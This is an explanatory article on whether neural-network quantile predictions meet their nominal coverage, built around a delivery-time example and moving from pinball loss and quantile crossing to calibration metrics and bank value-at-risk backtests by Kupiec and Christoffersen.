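# Do Learned Conditional Quantiles Meet Their Nominal Coverage? How to Check Neural Network Uncertainty Estimates

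## What does it mean for a predicted quantile to have the right coverage?

A quantile is the value that a stated share of outcomes fall at or below, so 90% of outcomes fall at or below the 90% quantile, and the 50% quantile is the median. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, predicts quantiles for individual cases from other information about them. Ordinary regression gives one best guess per case, whereas quantile regression gives a value that the outcome should stay under with a chosen frequency. This is useful to grid operators, banks, hospitals and weather services, which have to plan for bad days as well as typical ones. Neural networks now make many of these predictions. According to *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026), quantile outputs have become standard among the leading large models for time series forecasting.

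The usual test of such a model is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall at or below the predicted quantile. The nominal level is the share that should fall there. If 86% of new outcomes fall at or below a model's predicted 90% quantiles, its coverage is 4 percentage points below nominal. A coverage table lists these shares for each level.

### Quantiles of a delivery time

Suppose a restaurant records ten delivery times, in minutes: 18, 21, 22, 24, 25, 27, 30, 33, 38 and 52. Nine of the ten deliveries took 38 minutes or less, so 38 is the 90% quantile of this sample. Five took 25 minutes or less, so the median is 25. *Quantile methods* (Arellano, 2009) formally defines the quantile at level τ (tau), a number between 0 and 1, as the smallest value r for which F(r) ≥ τ, where F(r) is the probability of an outcome at or below r.

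The word "smallest" matters when many outcomes share the same value. In Arellano's example, a variable takes the values 1 to 5 with equal probability. Its 25% quantile is 2, because only 20% of outcomes are at or below 1. But 40% of outcomes are at or below 2, so even the true quantile covers 40% instead of the nominal 25%. A coverage check on star ratings or small counts can therefore show a gap that a better model would not close. With a continuous outcome, such as a finely measured time, F(r) equals τ exactly at the true quantile, so this gap does not occur.

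The restaurant also knows some inputs for each delivery before the rider leaves, such as the distance. The conditional quantile is the quantile among deliveries with the same inputs. For a 2 km trip, the 10% and 90% quantiles might be 12 and 28 minutes, and for an 8 km trip they might be 27 and 55 minutes. The restaurant should then quote 55 minutes to a customer 8 km away, even if the 90% quantile over all trips is different.

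Two quantiles form the ends of a prediction interval. The range from 12 to 28 minutes is an 80% interval for the short trip, since 10% of outcomes fall below it and 10% above. The standard method, also used in *Nonparametric Quantile Regression* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), splits the misses evenly between the two ends, so a 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The long trip's 80% interval is 28 minutes wide, while the short trip's is 16. Showing this difference in width is most of what quantile regression adds to a point forecast.

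### The pinball loss

A network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Squared error leads it to the mean. To reach a quantile, the loss has to be lopsided. For an outcome y, a prediction r and a miss u = y − r, the pinball loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τ·u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)·|u| if u < 0.

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for each minute the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.1 for each minute it falls short. At τ = 0.5, both rates are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

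For the ten deliveries, predicting 25 minutes every time gives an average loss of 5.1 at τ = 0.9. Predicting 33 minutes lowers the loss to 2.8, and predicting 38 lowers it to 2.3, but predicting 60 raises it to 3.1.

The general argument is short. Raise the prediction r by a tiny amount. A share F(r) of outcomes lies at or below r, and each of these now costs (1 − τ) more per minute of change. The remaining share, 1 − F(r), lies above r, and each of those costs τ less. So the expected loss changes at the rate

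(1 − τ)·F(r) − τ·(1 − F(r)) = F(r) − τ.

When r is below the quantile, F(r) is less than τ and raising r lowers the average loss. For example, F is 0.8 between 33 and 38 minutes, so the slope of the loss is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and raising r from 33 to 38 lowers the average loss from 2.8 to 2.3. When F(r) is greater than τ, raising r increases the loss. The minimum is where F(r) = τ, which is the quantile. If F is flat at τ, as it is between 38 and 52 minutes in the sample, every value in that range gives the same minimum loss, and the convention is to take the smallest.

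F(r) is also the coverage of r, so the slope of the expected pinball loss equals the coverage gap, and training on this loss pushes coverage towards its nominal level. As Khwaja and colleagues point out, the gradient for a single outcome takes only three values (−τ, 0 and 1 − τ), depending on whether the outcome is above, equal to or below the prediction. An outcome one minute over the prediction and an outcome one hour over it therefore contribute the same gradient.

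The same argument applies separately to every set of inputs. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) uses this to show that the true conditional quantile has the smallest expected loss of all possible functions of the inputs. A real network may not reach this minimum, because it has a finite training set, can represent only some functions, and may stop training early. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) notes that quantile regression has no coverage guarantee for finite samples. Coverage has to be tested on new deliveries, because 38 minutes was chosen to cover nine of the ten recorded ones.

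### One network, many quantiles

Taylor proposed the first quantile regression neural networks in 2000, according to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022). An older design, still used as a baseline, has a single output neuron and predicts one quantile level, so a user who wants an interval must train two networks independently. This weakness motivates the design in *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network with Ad Hoc Prevention of Quantile Crossing* (2024).

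Most current models predict all the quantile levels with one network. Shared layers turn the inputs into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small final layer, the head, uses it to compute one output per level. The forecasting model in *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) has nine such outputs, each a linear function of the same final-layer representation, and is trained on the pinball loss averaged over the nine levels and all observed time steps. Toto 2.0, a family of forecasting models from the monitoring company Datadog with up to 2.5 billion parameters, also predicts nine levels, from 10% to 90%. Its predecessor instead fitted a mixture of Student-t distributions, which became numerically unstable as the models grew.

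The number of quantile levels varies between models. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, use 19 levels, spaced five percentage points apart, and suggest interpolating between them. *TabICLv2* (2026), a model for tabular data, uses 999. The choice of levels limits which coverage claims can be checked. If a model's outermost outputs are the 10% and 90% quantiles, its widest interval is 80%, so a claim about its 95% coverage would rest on extrapolation.

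Predicting quantiles on a transformed scale and converting them back does not change their coverage, as long as the transformation is increasing. For example, the 90% quantile of the logarithm of a delivery time is the logarithm of the 90% quantile of the delivery time, though the same is not generally true of means. Toto 2.0 relies on this property of quantiles. The request rates in its data range from tens to millions per second, so it predicts on a compressed scale and converts the results back.

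Sharing a network body across the quantile outputs does not by itself keep them in order. True quantiles never decrease as the level rises, but predicted ones can cross. For example, a network might predict 47 minutes as the 80% quantile and 44 as the 90% quantile of the same delivery time, which would imply a probability of minus 10% for an arrival between 44 and 47 minutes. When analysts fit each level separately to data with a complicated, varying spread, more than 80% of cases can contain a crossing, according to *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025). That figure counts a case even if only one adjacent pair is out of order.

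Training all quantile levels together reduces crossing, and adding a penalty reduces it further. Brettin and Zanna added to the loss the amount by which any predicted quantile exceeded the one for the next higher level. On a simulated dataset with a bounded outcome, the average share of test cases with a crossing fell from over 25% to under 3%. Tang and colleagues use the same kind of penalty and prove that the true quantiles still minimise the expected loss, because they never cross and so incur no penalty. With limited data, a heavier penalty biases the estimates more.

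A network can also be designed so that its quantiles never cross, by having each output add a positive increment to the one below. Brettin and Zanna found that this design tended to predict the quantiles less accurately than networks that output them directly, on all three of their simulated datasets.

The remedy that takes the least compute is to sort the outputs after prediction. Toto 2.0 does this, and so does TabICLv2 by default, where crossings are rare and sorting runs much faster than isotonic regression (the method that finds the closest ordered set of values). Sorting can move a value to a different level from the one the network learned it for. Suppose the delivery above takes 45 minutes. Before sorting, it counts as covered at the 80% level and missed at the 90% level. After sorting, it counts as missed at 80% and covered at 90%. Sorting keeps the total number of hits across levels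 the same but can move hits from lower levels to higher ones, so two coverage tables for the same network can differ if only one analyst sorted the outputs.

### Marginal, conditional, and the two sides of the median

A predicted quantile has the right coverage when

P(Y ≤ predicted quantile) = τ

for a new case. Everything then depends on which new cases the probability ranges over. Marginal coverage averages over all of them, in the proportions in which they turn up. Conditional coverage holds the inputs fixed and asks for the share τ among 2 km trips, and again among 8 km trips, and so on for every combination of inputs. The true conditional quantile satisfies both. A predicted one may satisfy only the marginal version, for instance by covering 94% of short trips and 78% of long ones when three trips in four are short.

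Romano and colleagues propose a useful middle ground between overall and conditional coverage, which is to require nominal coverage within each of a few named groups. Their example is a college that predicts applicants' grades and wants its 90% intervals to contain the true grade for 90% of each group. This is far weaker than conditional coverage, but an analyst can check it by counting if each group has enough cases.

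The coverage of an interval is the share of outcomes that land inside it. For a continuous outcome and uncrossed quantiles, it equals the upper quantile's coverage minus the lower one's. If the 5% quantile covers 8% of outcomes and the 95% quantile covers 92%, the 90% interval covers 84%. An interval can have the right coverage even when its quantiles don't. If the 5% quantile covers 9% and the 95% quantile covers 99%, the interval covers 90% of outcomes, but both of its ends are too high.

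For levels above the median, Bai and colleagues call coverage less than τ under-coverage and coverage greater than τ over-coverage. Below the median, the directions are reversed. If 14% of deliveries arrive by the predicted 10% quantile, coverage is above nominal, but the quantile is too close to the middle of the distribution, as is a 90% quantile that covers 86%. Both errors make the predicted spread too narrow, so it makes sense to call both under-coverage.

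| Predicted quantile | Outcomes at or below it | Position of the prediction | Predicted spread | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | too low | too narrow | under-coverage |
| 90% | 94% | too high | too wide | over-coverage |
| 10% | 14% | too high | too narrow | under-coverage |
| 10% | 6% | too low | too wide | over-coverage |

Neither word applies to the median. A predicted median that covers 54% of outcomes is too high, but its coverage doesn't show whether the predicted spread is too wide or too narrow.

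For Bai and colleagues, under-coverage is typically a failure, while over-coverage is conservative and usually tolerable. That is reasonable for a safety margin but less so for delivery estimates. A restaurant that quotes three hours for every order may cover nearly 100% of deliveries, but the quote doesn't help customers know when their food will arrive.

### The other meaning of coverage

Statisticians also use "coverage" for a property of confidence intervals, which papers on quantile regression often report. A confidence interval for a quantile shows how uncertain the estimate is. For example, with limited data, we might conclude that the true 90% quantile for a 2 km trip is probably between 26 and 31 minutes. The coverage of a confidence interval is how often, over many repeated samples, an interval computed the same way contains the true quantile, regardless of how many individual delivery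 times fall inside it.

In *Nonparametric Dyadic Quantile Regression*, Bravo, Li and Li (2026) study data on pairs, such as trade between two countries. They simulated such data so that they would know the true quantiles, and in each of 1,000 repetitions they computed a 95% confidence interval for the quantile at one fixed input. When pairs with a common member shared some of their random variation, the intervals contained the true quantile in 83.4% to 92.1% of repetitions, depending on the quantile level and the sample size. When the pairs varied independently, the range was 92.4% to 98.1%.

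Their results for five quantile levels look much like a table of outcome coverage, but the targets differ. In a confidence-interval table, the target is 95% in every row, so the 92.1% coverage for the median in the largest sample with shared variation is a modest shortfall. In a table of outcome coverage, the target for the median would be 50%, and 92.1% would mean that the predicted median was far too high. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the 28-minute quantile, eventually almost to a point, but the 80% prediction interval for a 2 km trip stays about 16 minutes wide because such trips vary that much.

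## How is coverage measured on simulated and on real data?

Measuring outcome coverage means counting cases, and choosing which cases to count requires the most care. The usual procedure on real data has five steps.

1. Split the data at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set. An analyst who plans to adjust the quantiles after training also sets aside a calibration set.
2. Fit the network to the training set, and use the validation set to decide when to stop.
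3. Predict every quantile for every test case.
4. At each level, count the test outcomes at or below their predicted quantiles, and divide by the number of test cases.
5. Repeat everything with a new random seed, and average the results.

Step 4 as a formula, for N test cases with inputs x_i, outcomes y_i and predicted quantiles q_τ(x_i), is

coverage(τ) = (1/N) · Σ 1{y_i ≤ q_τ(x_i)},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

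Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, followed this procedure on 57 tabular datasets. They used 65% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing, and averaged over five random splits. Their smallest dataset has 135 cases, which leaves about 13 for testing, so a single outcome changes the coverage by more than 7 percentage points. Bai and colleagues used an 80/20 split and eight seeds, with each seed changing the split, the network's starting weights and the order of the training cases. Repeating runs in this way tests the training recipe as a whole rather than one particular network.

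Some small decisions also affect the count. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which compares 14 large pretrained forecasting models on 55 dataset configurations, counts an outcome exactly equal to the predicted quantile as covered and leaves missing outcomes out of the calculation. Some of the models don't output quantiles. For those that generate possible futures, the paper draws 100 per forecast and computes the quantiles from that sample.

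When there are several datasets, measured coverage also depends on how the results are averaged. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting model with 102 million parameters on 97 tasks. When they pooled all forecast steps, which gave tasks with more steps more weight, coverage was close to nominal at every level. When they weighted all tasks equally, coverage was 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points too low at every level from 20% upwards. The shortfall came from tasks with few forecast steps. The pooled figure suits someone who cares about the average forecast, and the equally weighted figure suits someone applying the model to one new dataset.

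### Counting on the training data

Coverage measured on the training set tends to be close to nominal, however little the network has learned, because training on the pinball loss pushes coverage towards nominal on those same cases. If the network can shift all its predictions by a constant, then at the minimum of the training loss it covers a share τ of the training cases, give or take ties.

The 90% quantile of the ten recorded delivery times, 38 minutes, covers nine of them. If an eleventh order resembles the others, its delivery time is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. It is no longer than the ninth recorded time only if it takes one of the first nine places. So a quantile chosen this way covers, on average, 9/11 of new deliveries, or 82%, rather than 90%.

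More flexible models can do worse. Bai and colleagues analysed a linear model with many more parameters than training cases, which reproduces every training outcome exactly. Its training coverage is 100% at every nominal level, since ties count as covered. They proved that its coverage on new cases is close to 50% at every level, because the fitted function is the same whichever quantile the analyst chooses.

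Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, plotted training and test coverage while a neural network trained on simulated data to produce 90% intervals. Test coverage was far below training coverage, and the gap was still large when the validation loss was lowest, which is when an analyst would normally stop training.

Adjusting the predictions on the training set does not solve this problem. *Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning* (2021) deals with several outcomes at once, so it predicts regions instead of intervals. In one experiment, the regions from three methods were scaled to cover exactly 90% of the training cases, but they covered between 75.6% and 88.5% of the test cases on two real datasets.

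When data are scarce, setting aside a test set leaves even less for fitting the model. Leave-one-out coverage is an alternative. To compute it, one fits the model to all cases but one, checks whether the prediction covers the left-out outcome, and repeats this for every case. Done directly, this takes as many fits as there are cases. In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) found a link between leave-one-out coverage and quantities that already appear in the solution of a single quantile regression, which cuts the computation considerably.

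### What a simulation adds

A real dataset usually has one outcome for each exact set of inputs. Nobody can check a 90% quantile against one outcome, so coverage on real data is always an average over many cases. In a simulation the analyst chooses the true distribution, and can work out the coverage for each input from it:

coverage at x = F(q_τ(x) | x),

where F(· | x) is the true cumulative distribution of outcomes for input x. Averaging this over the inputs gives the marginal coverage. There is no test set and hence no counting error. Bai and colleagues used this shortcut in their simulations with 100 inputs, where the average over inputs also reduces to a formula.

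Suppose a restaurant's trips are split equally among distances of 2 km, 5 km and 8 km, and delivery times at each distance follow a normal distribution. The means are 20, 30.5 and 41 minutes, and the standard deviations are 6, 8.5 and 11 minutes, so longer trips are less predictable. These figures match the 10% and 90% quantiles used earlier for 2 km and 8 km trips.

The true quantile is the mean plus z_τ standard deviations, where z_τ is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.28 at the 90% level). Suppose a network has learned the right mean for each distance but uses a standard deviation of 7 minutes for all of them. Its predicted quantile is the mean plus 7·z_τ. Its coverage at a given distance is Φ(7·z_τ / s), where s is the true standard deviation at that distance and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

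For an 8 km trip, the network's 90% quantile is 41 + 7 × 1.28, or 50 minutes, while the true 90% quantile is 55 minutes. The coverage of the network's quantile is Φ(8.97/11) = 79.3%. The same calculation at the other levels and distances gives this table.

| Nominal level | 2 km | 5 km | 8 km | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 24.4% | 29.6% | 23.4% |
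| 30% | 27.0% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 38.4% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 41.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 61.6% | 58.3% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| 70% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 75.6% | 70.4% | 76.6% |
| 90% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 79.3% | 86.0% |

The last column shows the result a very large real test set would give. The gap at the 90% level is 4 points. It is nearly 11 points for the longest trips, and the predicted spread is too wide for the shortest trips.

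On real data, measuring coverage within named groups, as Romano and colleagues propose, reveals some of the differences that an overall figure hides. Feldman and colleagues simulated a dataset with 80% of the cases in a majority group and 20% in a minority group whose outcomes were noisier. They drew 7,000 cases, trained on 5,040, tested on 1,400 and repeated this over 30 random splits. In the version with milder noise, the 90% intervals covered 79.6% of the majority and 66.3% of the minority. Coverage over all cases together would be about 77%, close to the majority's figure and more than 10 points above the minority's.

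Simulations can also serve as a control. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained forecasting models on two artificial series, one of pure noise and one in which each value was 0.9 times the previous value plus a little noise. The models did not mistake the noise for patterns. ARIMA, a classical method that could in principle be perfect on such series, predicted the median well but had less accurate coverage than the pretrained models.

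A simulation's result holds for an invented distribution, which limits its usefulness. As a compromise, Bai and colleagues kept the inputs of a real medical-expenditure dataset and replaced the outcomes with artificial ones generated from a linear model fitted to the real data. They then knew that a linear quantile was the correct form, so any remaining gap in coverage had to come from estimation. Coverage was much the same with the artificial outcomes as with the real ones, which suggests that the shortfall on the real data wasn't due to the linear model being the wrong shape.

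### Summaries of the table

Nine rows are awkward when there are dozens of models and datasets. The most common single-number summary is the probabilistic calibration error, the average absolute gap between coverage and nominal level:

PCE = (1/M) · Σ |coverage(τ_j) − τ_j|,

where τ_1 to τ_M are the levels in the table. For the imperfect delivery network, the gaps in the last column run from 4.0 points at the ends to zero at the median, and the PCE is just under 2.5 points, or 0.025.

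With levels from 10% to 90%, the PCE lies between 0 and 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when the predictions are all above the outcomes or all below them. As a loose guide, Adler and colleagues treat models scoring under 0.05 as much better calibrated than models scoring above 0.15. Even a perfectly calibrated model scores a little above zero on a finite test set, so Dheur and Ben Taieb plotted the score of a simulated perfect model next to each real score. They note that some papers average the squared gaps instead, without taking a square root. The delivery network scores 0.0008 on that version instead of 0.025, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

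The order of averaging also matters here. If we compute the PCE separately for each distance and then average, we get 4.2 points instead of 2.5, because over-coverage on short trips no longer offsets under-coverage on long ones. The same thing happens in forecasting when the PCE is computed separately for each step, such as one hour ahead and 24 hours ahead. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports that the step-by-step PCE was 40% larger on average than the pooled one. The paper also includes a stricter measure that groups forecasts by the predicted value.

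A reliability diagram plots coverage against the nominal level for all the levels, so a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The delivery network's curve starts above the diagonal (14% at the 10% level), crosses it at the median and ends below it (86% at the 90% level). A curve flatter than the diagonal, like this one, means that the predicted spread is too narrow, and a steeper one means that it is too wide. A curve that stays on one side of the diagonal means that the predictions are too high or too low throughout. Dheur and Ben Taieb add a band that shows how far a calibrated model's curve might deviate from the diagonal by chance.

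The third summary uses the probability integral transform (PIT) of each outcome, which is the level at which the outcome falls in its predicted distribution. For example, the imperfect network's 90% quantile for an 8 km delivery is 50 minutes, so one that takes 50 minutes has a PIT value of 0.90. Under the true distribution, the value would be 0.79. An outcome has a PIT value of at most τ exactly when it is at or below the predicted τ quantile, so the share of PIT values up to τ is the coverage at τ. If the model is calibrated, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bar of a ten-bar histogram holds 10% of them.

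For the delivery network, the two outer bars hold 14% each and the middle ones just under 9% each. This U shape usually means the predicted spread is too narrow, so too many outcomes land in the extremes of their predicted distributions. A hump in the middle suggests the spread is too wide. The histogram contains the same information as the reliability diagram, but most people find the tails easier to see in the histogram. If a model outputs only nine quantiles, the analyst has to interpolate between them to approximate the PIT values, and outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles get a value of 0 or 1.

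### One-sided quantiles and intervals

Many papers report only the coverage of intervals, which can hide errors in the quantiles at either end. To show how large these errors can be, the table compares the first network with a second one over all trips. The second network has the correct standard deviation at each distance but predicts every quantile 2 minutes too high.

| | Nominal | Same spread for all trips | All quantiles 2 minutes too high |
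|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 10% quantile | 10% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| At or below the median | 50% | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| At or below the 90% quantile | 90% | 86.0% | 93.7% |
| Inside the 80% interval | 80% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Average width of the 80% interval | 21.8 min | 17.9 min | 21.8 min |
| PCE, nine levels | 0 | 2.5 points | 7.7 points |

When the interval moves up by 2 minutes, it loses 5.2% of outcomes at the bottom and gains 3.7% at the top, so its coverage falls by only 1.5 points. The median's coverage, however, is off by nearly 10 points. Meyer and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting coverage both per quantile and per interval.

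Adler and colleagues also summarize interval coverage with the centered calibration error. It subtracts the coverage of the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals from their nominal levels and averages the signed differences, so a positive value means that the intervals contain too few outcomes on average. The first network scores 5.6 points and the shifted one 1.2, which reverses their ranking by PCE. The shifted network is better for a restaurant that quotes each customer a time window, while the first is better for a kitchen that plans around the median.

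The table has a row for width because coverage does not measure how narrow a predicted interval is. Adler and colleagues report relative width, which is the width of the predicted interval divided by the distance between the same two quantiles of the observed outcomes. Low coverage together with a small width indicates overconfidence.

### Outcomes that are often exactly zero

All of this assumes a continuous outcome. But sales of a slow-moving product or the output of a solar panel are often exactly zero. A value like this, which occurs with positive probability, is called a point mass. The true quantile in Arellano's example had a gap of 15 points, and the gap can be far bigger with a large point mass.

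Solar power at night is always zero, so every quantile of its true distribution is zero and covers 100% of outcomes. A perfect forecast therefore has a coverage gap of 1 − τ at level τ, which is 90 points at the 10% level, 50 points at the median and 10 points at the 90% level. Its PCE is 0.5, the worst possible score.

The same forecasting benchmark includes a less extreme case, a dataset of car-part sales in which 79% of the outcomes are zero. Suppose every part had the same 79% chance of selling nothing in a given month. The true quantiles from 10% to 70% would all be zero and each would cover 79% of outcomes, so only the 80% and 90% quantiles could have the right coverage. A perfect forecast would then have a PCE of 0.30, twice the value that Adler and colleagues use as an example of poor calibration.

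Small prediction errors also have a large effect on coverage here. A network that predicts −0.01 sales as the 30% quantile has 0% coverage, while one that predicts +0.01 has 79%, although the difference would not matter to a shop. One of the 14 forecasting models predicted negative lower quantiles for parts with low demand, and those quantiles had 0% coverage.

A simple check is to compute the share of outcomes strictly below the predicted quantile and the share at or below it. For a true quantile, the nominal level lies between the two shares. In the car-parts example, 0% of outcomes are strictly below the 30% quantile and 79% are at or below it, so the 30% level passes. For a continuous outcome, the two shares are equal and this is the ordinary coverage check. It also helps to check how often the most common value occurs before reading any coverage table. In four of the 55 configurations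 in the forecasting comparison, a single value made up more than 40% of the outcomes.

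## How much of a gap between coverage and nominal level can be chance?

Measured coverage varies from one test set to another. The delivery network that used the same spread for every trip has a true coverage of 86% at its 90% level, but a restaurant that checked it on 100 new deliveries might find 82 covered, or 90. Even a perfect 90% quantile covers 86 or fewer of 100 deliveries about 12% of the time, so a 4-point gap on 100 cases is weak evidence against a network.

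To work out the typical size of such luck, score each test case 1 if it is covered and 0 if it is not. If the true coverage is c, the score averages c. The squared score is the same number, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so it also averages c. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, which is c − c², or c(1 − c). Variances of independent cases add up, so the count over m cases has variance m·c(1 − c). Dividing the count by m divides the variance by m², and the square root gives the standard error of the coverage:

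√(c(1 − c)/m).

For a perfect quantile, c = τ. The formula still holds when the network covers short trips more often than long ones, because a randomly drawn trip has one overall chance of being covered. But the formula applies to only one trained network. A new training sample would produce a different network with a different true coverage, and the formula doesn't include that source of error.

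| Independent test cases | 50% level | 90% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.95 points | 0.31 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

A perfect quantile's coverage falls within 1.96 standard errors of the nominal level about 95% of the time. The delivery network's 4-point gap is 1.3 standard errors with 100 test cases and 4.2 with 1,000.

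In percentage points, the standard error of coverage is largest at the median, because τ(1 − τ) peaks there. Relative to the tail probability 1 − τ, however, it grows as τ increases. With 100 cases, the standard error at the median is 5 points, a tenth of the 50% of outcomes that should lie above it. At the 99% quantile, it is about 1 point, as large as the 1% of outcomes that should lie above that quantile. A 99% quantile that covers 98 of 100 outcomes is therefore only about one standard error off, even though twice as many outcomes exceeded it as should have.

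### When misses are rare

The 1.96 rule relies on the count being roughly normally distributed, which holds when at least five or so outcomes are expected on each side of the quantile. At the 99% level, that takes 500 cases. With 100 cases, a perfect 99% quantile has no exceedances (outcomes above the quantile) 37% of the time, one 37%, two 18% and three 6%. The chance of four or more is 1.8%, while the normal approximation gives 0.6%.

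Suppose a 99% quantile covers 97 of 100 test outcomes. The usual normal interval for the true coverage is 97% plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, or 93.7% to an impossible 100.3%. The Wilson interval contains every coverage level within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is computed from that level. It runs from 91.5% to just under 99.0%, so it narrowly excludes the nominal level. The exact interval contains every coverage level that gives a result at least this extreme, on the same side, a probability of at least 2.5%. It runs from 91.5% to 99.4%, so it includes the nominal level. The exact interval is the better guide here, because a perfect 99% quantile is exceeded three or more times in 100 cases 7.9% of the time.

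True coverage is also uncertain when all 100 outcomes are covered, even though the normal interval then has zero width. A quantile with true coverage c covers all 100 with probability c¹⁰⁰, which is above 2.5% if c is at least 96.4%. The analyst can therefore rule out a true coverage of 95% but not 97%.

### Kupiec's test of the exceedance rate

Banks have checked their quantile forecasts, called value-at-risk, against daily outcomes since the 1990s. The 99% value-at-risk is the loss a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, a bank must count how many times its losses exceeded the forecast over the last 250 trading days, and its capital requirement rises if there were too many.

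The standard test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares two explanations of the count. In one, the exceedance probability is the promised p. In the other, it is the observed share π. With T₁ exceedances and T₀ other days, the test statistic, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets it out, is twice the log of the ratio of the two likelihoods:

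LR = 2·[T₁·ln(π/p) + T₀·ln((1 − π)/(1 − p))].

If the forecast is accurate and the days are independent, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

A bank with five exceedances in 250 days has a rate of 2% instead of 1%. The first term is 5·ln 2 = 3.47 and the second is 245·ln(0.98/0.99) = −2.49. Their sum is 0.98, so LR is 1.96 and the p-value is 16%. The test does not reject the forecast, although there were twice as many exceedances as expected. Six exceedances give an LR of 3.56, which still passes, and seven give 5.50, which fails.

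A forecast with zero exceedances scores 5.03 and also fails, this time for being too cautious. That value relies on the usual convention that 0·ln 0 = 0. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, calls the statistic undefined in this case because it contains the logarithm of zero. An accurate forecast has no exceedances in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test rejects accurate forecasts 9.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%, mostly for having no exceedances.

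The power of a test is its chance of rejecting a wrong forecast. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists exact binomial probabilities for 250 independent days, which can be used to calculate the power at the 99% level. In the table, Kupiec's cut-off is seven exceedances. The Committee's "amber zone" of doubtful forecasts begins at five, and its "red zone" begins at ten.

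| True coverage of the 99% quantile | 5 or more exceedances | 7 or more | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 10.8% | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 56.1% | 23.6% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 87.2% | 62.5% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 97.3% | 87.5% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 96.9% | 80.5% |

With a year of data, Kupiec's cut-off therefore fails to detect a quantile with 97% coverage more than a third of the time, and one with 98% coverage about three-quarters of the time. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps both false alarms and missed errors rare. Campbell reports that the power Kupiec found for 97% coverage was 65% with a cut-off of eight, but that must refer to a cut-off of seven, since the power at eight is only 48%. With two years of data, the power for 97% coverage rises to about 90%.

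A 2-point gap in coverage can mean a much larger percentage shortfall in a bank's capital. For normally distributed losses, the 97% quantile is 1.88 standard deviations above the mean and the 99% quantile is 2.33. Campbell calculates that a bank that reports its 97% quantile as its 99% quantile holds 20% too little capital, or 27% too little if losses follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails.

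### Christoffersen's test of clustering

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the days, so five exceedances in one fortnight give the same statistic as five spread over the year. But a cluster like that suggests that the forecast reacts too slowly when markets become more volatile. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised earlier work for checking only the overall rate and proposed a framework for conditional evaluation.

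His test checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another one. It uses four counts of consecutive days: n₀₁ is the number of times an ordinary day was followed by an exceedance, n₁₁ is the number of times an exceedance was followed by another, and n₀₀ and n₁₀ are the matching counts for days followed by an ordinary day. The test compares a model with two exceedance probabilities, one after an ordinary day and one after an exceedance, with a model that has a single probability for all days.

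Suppose the bank's five exceedances consist of two pairs on consecutive days and one on its own, with none on the first or last day of the year. Then n₁₁ = 2, n₀₁ = 3, n₁₀ = 3 and n₀₀ = 241. The exceedance rate is 3/244, or 1.2%, after an ordinary day and 2/5, or 40%, after an exceedance. The rate over all 249 pairs is 5/249. The log-likelihoods are

- two rates: 241·ln(241/244) + 3·ln(3/244) + 3·ln(3/5) + 2·ln(2/5) = −19.54
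- one rate: 244·ln(244/249) + 5·ln(5/249) = −24.49

Twice the difference is 9.9, far above 3.84, which gives a p-value of about 0.2%. The chi-squared approximation could be poor with so few exceedances, but counting arrangements gives nearly the same probability. If five exceedances fall at random among 250 days, the chance that at least two of them directly follow another is 0.19%. So the forecast clearly fails this test, although it passed Kupiec's.

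Adding the two statistics tests the rate and the clustering together, as *Markov Switch Smooth Transition HYGARCH Model* (2018) shows. The sum here is 11.9, above the critical value of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom.

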